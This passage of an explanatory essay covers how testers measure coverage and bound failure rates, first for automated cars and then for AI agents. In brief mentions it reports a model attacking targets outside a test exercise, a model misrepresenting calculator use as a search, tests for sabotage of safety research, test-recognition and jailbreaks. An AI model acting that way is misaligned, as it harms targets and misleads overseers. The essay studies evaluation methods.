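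Recordings have the advantage of containing only situations that really happened. Testers who rely on them assume that future traffic will resemble the recorded traffic, and that situations that were difficult for the recorded vehicle will be difficult for the new one. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt reject the second assumption. Suppose a driver follows too closely and almost hits a car that cuts in. An automated car that keeps a longer distance would have no trouble in the same traffic, but it might fail on a stretch of road the driver found uneventful. They conclude that replaying recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing, and that each new system needs new test cases. The EU's 2022 regulation on approving automated driving systems also calls for manufacturers to go beyond the parameter values in existing databases.

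As an alternative, Pretschner and colleagues propose searching for difficult cases in simulation, separately for each type of scenario. The search needs a numerical measure of danger, and a common one is the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 40 metres ahead that is 20 km/h slower gives 7.2 seconds, and one 10 metres ahead that is 50 km/h slower gives 0.72 seconds. The search runs a few settings, keeps the most dangerous, alters them slightly and repeats.

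This works if neighbouring settings produce similar results, so that rising danger leads the program towards a failure. If the camera loses sight of the other car only when the sun is at one particular angle, the program may never test settings near that angle. Hungar aims for a guarantee that the exploration has covered the critical cases. Any such guarantee needs a limit on how much the result can change between one tested setting and the next. For instance, if a single step can't reduce the closest approach by more than 2 metres, a run in which the cars stay at least 3 metres apart also rules out a collision at the neighbouring settings. Testers would have to justify that limit for the driving software as well as for the physics.

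A search can also find crashes that no driver could prevent. For example, two cars that are 5 metres apart and closing at 50 km/h collide after 0.36 seconds. The program will find many crashes like this unless testers specify which crashes a good driver would have avoided.

Engineers can also split the driving function into parts and test each one separately. For example, adding five levels of light and five of rain to the cut-in scenario raises the total from three million runs to 75 million. Light and rain mainly affect whether the car detects the other vehicle. If detection depends only on light, rain, the gap and the duration of the lane change, it needs 5 × 5 × 10 × 5 = 1,250 tests. The part that decides how to brake still needs the original three million. Adding the two gives 3,001,250 tests instead of 75 million.

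The saving depends on the engineers knowing everything that passes from one part to the other. Suppose heavy rain delays detection by half a second. In the cut-in at 100 km/h, the car loses almost 3 metres before it reacts. If the braking tests assumed instant detection, both parts could pass and the car could still crash. Engineers can add the delay to the braking tests as another parameter, but testing three possible delays would triple the number of those tests to nine million. A car that uses one neural network from camera to steering has no obvious place to split it.

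### Whether every type of scenario has come up

All of these methods choose runs within scenario types that somebody has already identified. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) argues that another type can always be found, because the cars operate in the real world. A manufacturer that collects types from test drives therefore needs a way to judge when it has collected enough.

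Probability theory has a standard model for this, the coupon collector's problem. A collector draws coupons at random and wants at least one of each type. If there are *n* equally likely types and the collector already has *k* of them, the next coupon is new with probability (*n* − *k*)/*n*, so the average wait for a new one is *n*/(*n* − *k*) draws. Adding up the waits gives an average total of

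*n* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*).

For 1,000 types of traffic scenario, this comes to about 7,485 draws. On average, the first 500 types take about 693 of those draws, and the last type takes 1,000. To be 95% sure of seeing all 1,000 types, a team needs about 9,900 draws.

Some real scenarios are more common than others. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes a simulation that accounts for this. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, records the number of draws, and repeats this many times. The team then picks the smallest number of draws that was enough in, say, 95% of the repetitions.

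Rare types largely determine the average number of draws needed to see all 1,000 types. If one type occurs once in a million draws, that average is at least a million, however common the other 999 are. Yet a large fleet could meet that type every few days, as Koopman and Fratrik warned. By the same calculation, the shop would need an average of about 3.4 million customer conversations to see each of the refund agent's 259,200 cells at least once, even if all the cells were equally common.

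The calculation also requires the team to know how many types exist, so the team can use it to show that drivers have met every known type, but not that the list is complete. The number of types depends partly on the engineers' choices. De Gelder and colleagues compare several published definitions of a scenario and accept that none is correct for every purpose. Suppose the 1,000 types consist of 500 events that can each involve either a car or a lorry. If the engineers stop distinguishing cars from lorries, 500 types remain, the average falls to about 3,396 draws, and the data look complete after much less driving.

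Seeing a scenario type is also not the same as testing it. A single recorded cut-in is enough to count the type as seen, but it is only one of the three million runs in the table.

### Conditions as a neural network distinguishes them

Ryan and McDermid argue in a 2024 position paper, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, that human categories such as rain, gaps and lorries may be the wrong ones for a neural network, which receives arrays of numbers. In one of their examples, an image-recognition network mistakes street art on a building for a bus. Another example is the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which the automated car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost information about her path. Any list of road users would include pedestrians and bicycles, but it would not have shown that the combination confused this software.

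Conversely, fog that troubles a human driver may be no problem for the network. Ryan and McDermid think longer lists and more training data will at best "plug a few more holes" and may give engineers false confidence.

Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers use the human description to design the system, then examine the trained network to find out where it works. Where the description and the network differ, engineers could add a safeguard or have the car detect when it has entered a weak region. They would retrain the network only if a gap was severe and they had no better remedy, because retraining can change where the network works and force them to redo part of the safety analysis. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is. Engineers would have to translate patterns inside the network into road conditions, and nobody has a general method for that.

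The paper reports no experiment, but the work on rotated digits by Cody and colleagues gives it some support. In that work, coverage predicted errors only when one of the factors came from a neural network's compression of the images. Regions found this way could help testers choose tests, but they are less useful for stating where a system has been validated, because the people who rely on that statement have to be able to check it. For example, a passenger can see that it is raining but can't see that the camera image has entered a region where the network performs poorly.

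### Adding probabilities to the operational design domain

Wiesbrock keeps the human categories and adds an operational profile, which records how often each kind of condition occurs in real use. He objects to relying on combinatorial testing for AI systems because it ignores these frequencies. A covering array may include a blizzard as often as a clear day, so a car's pass rate on these tests does not measure its error rate on the road.

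Wiesbrock's proposal of September 2026 starts from an ontology of the things a vehicle can meet and attaches probabilities to it. A complete profile of the cut-in scenario is hard to specify because it needs a probability for each of the three million combinations of parameter values. He instead asks engineers for the probability of each value of the eight parameters, 54 numbers in all, and for a description of how the parameters depend on one another.

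The dependencies matter because the probability of each condition alone doesn't determine how often conditions occur together. Suppose it rains 20% of the time and the road is slippery 25% of the time. The two coincide 5% of the time if they are independent, but 20% of the time if rain always makes the road slippery. In Wiesbrock's method, the engineer describes such a relationship as a function, and an algorithm calculates joint probabilities that fit both the function and the individual probabilities. If the engineer later adds another kind of weather, the algorithm recalculates the joint probabilities.

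Testers can use the finished model to draw representative test cases and work out how many they need for a given error rate and level of confidence. They can also reweight old test results for a new environment, or check whether the training data had the right mix. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains that must detect obstacles on the track. The description includes weather, signals, level crossings and people.

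This makes the profile manageable to write down, but someone still has to find out how often each condition occurs and describe the dependencies correctly. A factor missing from the ontology gets no probability. Representative tests also mostly repeat ordinary conditions. A set of 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of including a condition that occurs once in a million drives, so a manufacturer concerned about that condition has to test it deliberately.

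### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle, and the parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for parties to a separate agreement, including the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), those parties are expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the technical regulation into national law, and must explain if they cannot.

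Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries until the end of January 2027 to object. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

Both texts require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main provisions of Regulation 185 on scenarios. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a demanding interpretation, but the quoted wording is specific about what a manufacturer must document:

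- how it identifies and generates scenarios, using traffic data, expert knowledge and random methods
- that the scenarios include normal driving, critical situations in which the car must act promptly to avoid or soften a crash, and failures such as a broken sensor
- how it selects scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, including those in which the car must fall back to a safe state
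- how simulation, track tests and road tests together provide enough coverage to support the safety case.

Failures are therefore separate scenarios, much as the refund agent's table has a dimension for faults. The provisions also call for tests at and beyond the boundaries of the operational design domain (ODD).

An ODD description must list values and state how they depend on one another. Draft guidance on the safety case covers links between the attributes of an ODD. In April 2026, the British research group WMG proposed clarifying that links also exist between particular values, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). One example is "up to 130 km/h, but only 80 km/h in heavy rain", a conditional statement like the one the shop needed to exclude French phone calls. In *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains*, Hillen, Lorenz and colleagues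 (2025) reviewed standards, industry reports and research, and concluded that the engineering uses of an ODD differ too much for one description to support them all.

The provisions that Foretellix quotes set no minimum coverage. The manufacturer has to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", and the assessor judges whether the result is adequate. An assessor would learn very little from comparing percentages alone, because they depend on what each manufacturer counts. For the cut-in, a manufacturer that counts single parameter values could reach 100% coverage with ten runs, while counting pairs of values would require at least 100 runs and counting full combinations would require three million.

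The omission fits the drafts' general approach. When they came before the forum in March, Japan's representative explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). No fixed number would suit both a motorway shuttle and a city taxi, but without one, much depends on how thorough the assessors are. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) expects regulators to audit whether the manufacturer's analysis covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

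A proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would clarify that assessors may identify scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request additional tests. They could also vary the starting conditions and parameter ranges of scenarios the manufacturer had already tested. This would make it harder for a manufacturer to test only what its car does well, though assessors can't request conditions they haven't thought of either.

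UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. By that standard, a crash during a run counts against the car only if a competent driver would have avoided it.

After a car goes on sale, its manufacturer must monitor its performance and report on it, and the car must store safety-relevant data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises draft guidance from May 2026, which includes templates for these reports and thresholds that define a critical occurrence. Monitoring can reveal a type of scenario that nobody listed, but only after a car has encountered it on a public road.

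### From driving to general AI

The three levels of description apply easily to the refund agent. A functional scenario might be "A customer asks for a refund that the shop has already paid." The logical scenario could let the price vary from 5 to 500 euros, the time since the first refund from one minute to 30 days, and the age of the order record from zero to 24 hours. A concrete scenario might have a 60-euro order, a refund paid an hour ago and a record that is two hours old. Testing just before and just after the first refund appears in the record is also sensible, since the agent's behaviour may change at that point.

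The customer's message does not fit this scheme because messages have no natural order. So testers can't use a few runs to find where failures begin, or assume that a message similar to a safe one is also safe.

Testers of a general AI system also lack a measure of danger to guide their search for critical cases. In driving, time to collision falls gradually before a crash, so testers can distinguish a near miss from a safe run. When an agent correctly refuses a second refund, they have no comparable measure of how close it came to paying. They could repeat each scenario and use the share of failures as the measure, but every step of the search would then need many runs.

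Driving also has rules that apply to everyone on the same road. Engineers at different companies can agree that a car must not run a red light, and a regulator can judge every company's cars against the same standard of a competent driver. The shop can check the agent against its refund policy and consumer law, but another shop has a different policy, and a hospital using the same underlying model needs entirely different rules. A developer that offers the model for any task has no single set of rules to test it against, and no person competent at every task to compare it with.

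Data is also harder to share, because any company can film a public motorway but refund conversations are private. Customers may also write differently once they know software is answering.

Simulating the agent's tools is easier than simulating a car's sensors. A simulated camera image only approximates what a real camera would record, but the shop can connect its agent to a working copy of its order system, with a payment tool that behaves exactly like the real one. Customers remain difficult to simulate, because a language model playing a customer may be clearer, more patient or more honest than the people who write to the shop.

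Monitoring also applies to general AI, which may need it more because its developers can list fewer scenarios in advance. But its failures can be harder to notice than a car crash. If the refund agent wrongly tells a customer that she has no right to a refund, she may believe it, and the shop would have nothing to report.

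## What statistical sampling can show about conditions not tested

If the shop only wants to know how often its agent fails in ordinary use, it can draw test conversations at random from the operational profile instead of listing conditions. Each kind of condition will then appear about as often as it does in real life. Opinion polls work the same way, and a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

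### A bound from tests without a failure

Suppose the agent fails in a share *p* of conversations. One random conversation goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent ones all go well with probability

(1 − *p*)ᴺ.

For *p* = 1% and *N* = 299, this is 0.0495. An agent that fails at least 1% of the time therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 tests in a row. If the refund agent passes them all, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is below 1%. For other small values of *p*, the shop would need about 3/*p* tests.

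The formula does not include the number of cells, so the same 299 tests are enough whether the agent has 259,200 cells or infinitely many. Sampling also works for open-ended messages, because the shop can draw a message at random without listing every possible message.

The method comes from fields such as nuclear power, where computers shut down a reactor in an emergency. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) explains that testers should test each kind of emergency in proportion to how often it occurs. At the British power station Sizewell B, testers simulated 5,000 emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. The safety standard IEC 61508 also requires that test runs are independent and that testers can detect any failure.

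A reactor's protection system meets these conditions more easily than a refund agent. It normally resets after a shutdown, so one run doesn't affect the next, and the right response to a simulated emergency is almost always to shut down. The agent's test conversations may share a customer database, and its mistakes can be hard to spot. If the person or model judging the tests overlooks half the failures, 299 apparent passes support only the claim that the failure rate is below 2%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives more cautious bounds for assessors who doubt that their runs are independent.

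An agent that meets the limit can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing 299 runs in a row. The shop could plan in advance to accept one failure, but would need 473 runs. If the shop repairs the agent after a failure, it has to restart the test, since the repair may have introduced a new problem.

### Average use and single cells

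The 299 tests support a claim about the average over all conversations. To claim a failure rate below 1% in every cell, the shop would need 299 clean runs in each of the 259,200 cells, or 77.5 million in total. A hundred copies of the agent, each completing one run a minute, would take about a year and a half.

Even 299 runs per cell are too few to support a claim about all the cells at once. A cell with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing all 299 runs, so if every cell had that failure rate, nearly 13,000 would pass by chance. To keep the chance of even one such cell passing below 5%, the shop would need 1,539 runs in each cell, or about 399 million in total.

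The claim that the agent fails less than 1% of the time can be true even if it always fails in some conditions. Suppose French-speaking customers whose payment tool times out account for 0.9% of conversations, and the agent pays every one of them twice. The claim could still be true, and the shop would have about a 7% chance of drawing 299 conversations that include none of these customers. If all cells were equally common, 2,591 of them could fail every time and the average would still be below 1%. Real profiles include many rare cells, so the number could be far higher.

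Between these extremes, the shop can choose groups of cells that matter to it and sample each group separately. For example, sampling each of its 15 pairs of language and fault condition would take 15 × 299 = 4,485 runs. It would then have a bound for French customers during a timeout, but not for French business customers during a timeout.

### Very low failure rates

A 1% failure rate may be tolerable when the failure is a clumsy reply, but not when it is a payment to the wrong person. The table shows how many runs without a failure are needed to claim lower failure rates with 95% confidence.

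| Highest failure rate claimed | Clean runs needed | Time for a hundred copies at one run a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 5 hours |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 57 years |

The shop could run three million tests but would struggle to find that many realistic conversations to use in them. If it has 1,000 customer conversations a day, collecting three million would take more than eight years. It would also need a way to judge all the results reliably enough to notice one failure in a million.

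Cars can't be copied cheaply by the hundred, so collecting a large enough sample is much harder for them. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to safety* that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

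Stronger claims need far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, having an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common than deaths, so showing that the cars' injury rate is no higher than human drivers' would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or two months.

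These figures are calculated as if the distance driven were all anyone knew about the car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, objects that any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence in a vehicle before it drives. Its author and colleagues therefore calculated how much driving adds to that earlier confidence. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

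Two papers from 1993 had reached similar conclusions about aircraft. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight computer that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the computer would run for an average of about ten billion hours before failing, which would take a single test machine more than a million years and 10,000 machines 114 years. The paper makes an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. A refund agent has some of this advantage, because simulated customers don't have to pause between messages as real customers do.

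Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing is likely to continue. An observer who begins with no opinion about its reliability should give it a probability of

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

of surviving for a further time *t*. After 1,000 faultless hours, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini also looked at other grounds for confidence, including a developer's record, mathematical proofs and systems that compare several independently written programs. They concluded that combining these with testing helps, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

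Such low failure rates matter for chatbots because people use them so much. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of queries multiplied by the failure probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million would cause an average of 1,000 failures a day. To claim with 95% confidence that the model will average less than one failure a day, its developer would need about three billion tests without a failure. In general, the number of tests needed is about three times the number of uses the claim covers.

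### Replaying real conversations

Nobody has written an operational profile for a general-purpose chatbot, but its developer can sample past conversations instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. Another model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they repeated the check on real traffic to test their forecasts.

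OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across several releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, not to changes in what users asked. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

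In 11 of 20 categories, the replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 were closer than a simple guess that the rate would not change, but a statistical test showed no overall advantage. The forecasts did better on larger changes, where accuracy matters more. They were closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Replay also reduces the risk that a model will behave differently because it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost all conventional evaluations.

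But the method covers only the traffic it samples. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from software that connects directly to the model, so their forecasts don't apply to a shop's refund agent, which would connect this way. The method also cannot reliably measure rare failures. OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

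### When use changes

A bound on the failure rate in last year's conversations can sometimes carry over to next year's. Let cell *i* make up a share *pᵢ* of use, and let the agent fail in that cell at a rate *qᵢ*. The overall failure rate is

*Q* = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₘ*q*ₘ.

If the failure rate within each cell stays the same and no cell's share grows more than *r*-fold, then no term in the sum grows more than *r*-fold, so the new overall rate is at most *r* × *Q*. The shop can use this bound without knowing which cells are dangerous.

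Suppose French speakers rise from 10% of the shop's customers to 30%, and the mix of conversations within each language stays the same. French cells become three times as common and all others become rarer, so *r* = 3. The shop's bound rises from 1% to 3%.

The bound can rise much more when a rare condition becomes more common. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of emergency, which supports a failure rate below about 0.1%. The rarest kind accounts for 0.2% of emergencies and received six tests. If its share rises to 10.2%, *r* is 51 and the bound becomes about 5.1%. An exact calculation lowers this to 4.0%, which is still 40 times the original bound. If the testers had run 300 extra tests on that kind, the bound would have risen only to 0.22%. With 300 extra tests on each of the five kinds, the original bound would still hold if the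 share of any one kind rose by up to ten percentage points.

Those 1,500 extra tests are a small precaution for a system with five kinds of emergency. But 300 extra tests for each of the refund agent's cells would total 77.8 million, about as many as the shop would need to make a separate claim about every cell. The combinatorial explosion therefore returns if the shop wants protection against any change in the mix.

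It also affects *r* itself. If French speakers become three times as common and timeouts twice as common, independently of each other, French conversations with a timeout become six times as common. If one value of each of the twelve factors doubled its share independently, the cell combining those twelve values would become 4,096 times as common. Multiplying a 1% bound by 4,096 gives a figure far above 100%, which makes the bound useless even though no single share has more than doubled.

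For a new use, *r* has no finite value. If the shop has never had a Finnish customer, the first one is an increase from zero, which no finite multiple can describe, so earlier tests provide no bound for Finnish conversations. This problem arises more often with a general-purpose model, because people find new uses for it, and improvements to the model can encourage new uses. The premise that *qᵢ* stays constant can also fail, because customers may start sending longer or more complicated messages that still belong to the same cells in the shop's table.

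Adversarial users deliberately break the premise that future use will resemble past use. Suppose one sentence hidden in an attachment makes the agent pay twice, and that it occurs by accident in one conversation in a million. If a customer discovers it and posts it online, other people might soon use it in one conversation in 100, and the same agent would then make this mistake 10,000 times as often. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that jailbreaks can make catastrophic failures significantly more common than they were in testing. Random sampling from past use is therefore a poor basis for security claims, and testers also have to search for attacks.

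### Forecasting behaviours too rare to observe

A test sample may contain no failures but still include near misses. Jones and colleagues use these to forecast how a model will behave when it receives many more queries. For each query, they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, the elicitation probability is 0.1%, though a single test will probably show only a refusal.

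The forecast starts with a few hundred or a thousand queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. They then take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate rare floods, suggests that in this range the logarithm of the share of queries above a score often falls along a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten points and extend it to the share of interest, such as one query in 100,000.

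Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top query in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The top query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the top query in 100,000 about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated the risk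 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked them for a telling keyword. Their predictions of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

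Another experiment, by Jones and colleagues, comes closer to the problem of many deployments. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was bad, such as a bid for power. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They caution that a model may act differently when it isn't choosing from a list.

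The extrapolation only works if the worst queries in deployment are more extreme versions of those in the sample. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase, and no test query resembles that phrase, the misbehavior can't be predicted from the ten highest scores. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study users who adapt their attacks to the model. Their experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, although they expect forecasting for billions of queries to need only slightly more extrapolation.

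*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to a query when such answers are rare. The method samples from an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers often, and weights each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If half the unsafe model's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those, the original's rate is one in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of about this size with 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. It works on one query at a time, so a tester still has to choose the queries.

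Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search across prompts instead. Their program generates random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme answers, varies them and repeats. If it keeps a tenth of the prompts in each of four rounds, those left at the end represent about one prompt in 10,000. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. But the program builds its prompts from random numbers and another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of that other model. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the estimates as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as a measure of how often real users will encounter the behaviour.

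## What evaluations of general-purpose models cover

Most published results about general-purpose models compare models under fixed conditions. Testers choose some tasks, hold the instructions constant and change the model. The results support claims about those conditions, so readers need to know what the conditions were before relying on the results.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), published in 2022 by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University, set out its coverage as a grid. The rows were 16 core scenarios, each a task in a particular domain and language, such as summarising English news articles. The columns were seven qualities: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The team could measure 98 of the 112 cells, or 87.5%. Before HELM, developers had tested each model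 on an average of only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had not been tested on any of the same ones. HELM raised the average to 96% for 30 models.

The grid's seven columns are qualities to measure, not conditions that vary, so the 87.5% is not joint coverage of conditions. As a list of conditions, the grid has 16 entries, nine of which are forms of question answering. Liang and colleagues named some of the gaps, including the lack of trustworthiness measures and of question answering in neglected English dialects. The core scenarios also had no tools that could time out. These omissions are easy to see because HELM started from a map of possible uses and then marked the part it had tested.

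### Results with their conditions attached

Some recent tests state their setting precisely. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. The testers found no confirmed sabotage. This result covers one job in one kind of workplace, and it gives little reason to expect the same of a model that handles refunds, or of a later model in the same job.

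Another AISI test shows how switching off a single safeguard can limit the scope of a result. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, testers gave it cybersecurity exercises in which another language model simulated everything it could reach. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The testers had switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity, so the comparison indicates what each model attempts, but the rates don't apply to the product that customers use with the classifiers on.

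Developers publish their own results in system cards, which accompany a model's release, and in risk reports, which argue that the danger from a group of models is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides misalignment, a tendency to act against the developer's intentions, into a pervasive kind that would appear across most conditions and a context-dependent kind that would appear only in some. The report mainly argues that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but for the context-dependent kind it argues only that the expected harm is low.

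The second claim has to be weaker because a small random sample will probably miss a rare failure. Ten random tests would have a 99.9% chance of catching a model that misbehaved in half of all conditions, but only about a 0.004% chance if it misbehaved in just one of the refund agent's 259,200 cells. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

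### Five scores for a test suite

Other researchers try to measure how thorough a set of tests is. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents software that tests agents after a change and gives each test suite five coverage scores.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Tool | Share of the agent's tools that it used in at least one test |
| Path | Distinct sequences of actions observed, divided by an estimate of how many exist |
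| State | Number of distinct situations reached, converted to a score below 100% |
| Boundary | Share of extreme tool inputs tried, such as the smallest and largest payment |
| Model | Share of the intended language models tested |

The overall score is the geometric mean,

*C* = (*C*₁ × *C*₂ × *C*₃ × *C*₄ × *C*₅)^(1/5).

Bhardwaj chose the geometric mean because it penalises imbalance. A suite that tests none of the intended models scores zero overall, however well it does elsewhere. A partial gap lowers the score less. Four perfect scores and one of 50% give 87%, whereas the Agent Reliability Profile, which takes the minimum, would give 50%.

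A bigger problem is that each score is counted separately. Suppose the shop wants its refund agent to work with two language models. In tests with the first, the agent uses all six tools and every extreme input. With the second, its only test is looking up one order. The tool, boundary and model scores are all 100%, but five of the 12 pairs of tool and model were never tested, and no test has the second model make a payment.

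The path score comes closest to measuring combinations, since a path is a sequence of actions. Nobody knows how many paths an open-ended agent could take, so Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in a forest. If testers see *d* different paths, of which *f*₁ appear once and *f*₂ appear twice, the estimated total is

*d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

With 20 observed paths, eight of them seen once and four seen twice, the estimated total is 28 and the score is 71%. If the testers repeat the same tests until they have seen every path several times, *f*₁ falls to zero, the estimated total equals the number observed, and the score is 100%. The formula estimates how many paths these particular tests would eventually produce, so if the suite has no French customers, the estimate leaves out paths that only French customers would set off.

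The state score is 1 − e^(−*n*/*λ*), where *n* is the number of distinct situations reached and *λ* is the number the tester expects. Reaching the expected number gives 63%, but a tester who had expected half as many would report 86% for the same tests, so two teams can compare their scores only if they expected the same number. The score never reaches 100%, which makes sense because the list of possible situations has no end.

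AgentAssay handles repeated runs of a scenario better than combinations of conditions. It gives each scenario a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. If an agent needs a success rate of 85% and succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the plausible range for its true success rate is about 79% to 96%. That range includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the whole range lies above 85%, so the agent passes.

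In the paper's own experiments, Bhardwaj crossed five language models with three kinds of agent and ran each pair 50 times in each of seven set-ups, for a total of 5,250 runs. The scores don't require other evaluators to do the same. Adding a count of pairs would take little extra work, because Bhardwaj calculates coverage from recorded runs, which already show which tools and models occurred together.

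### Describing tasks by what they demand

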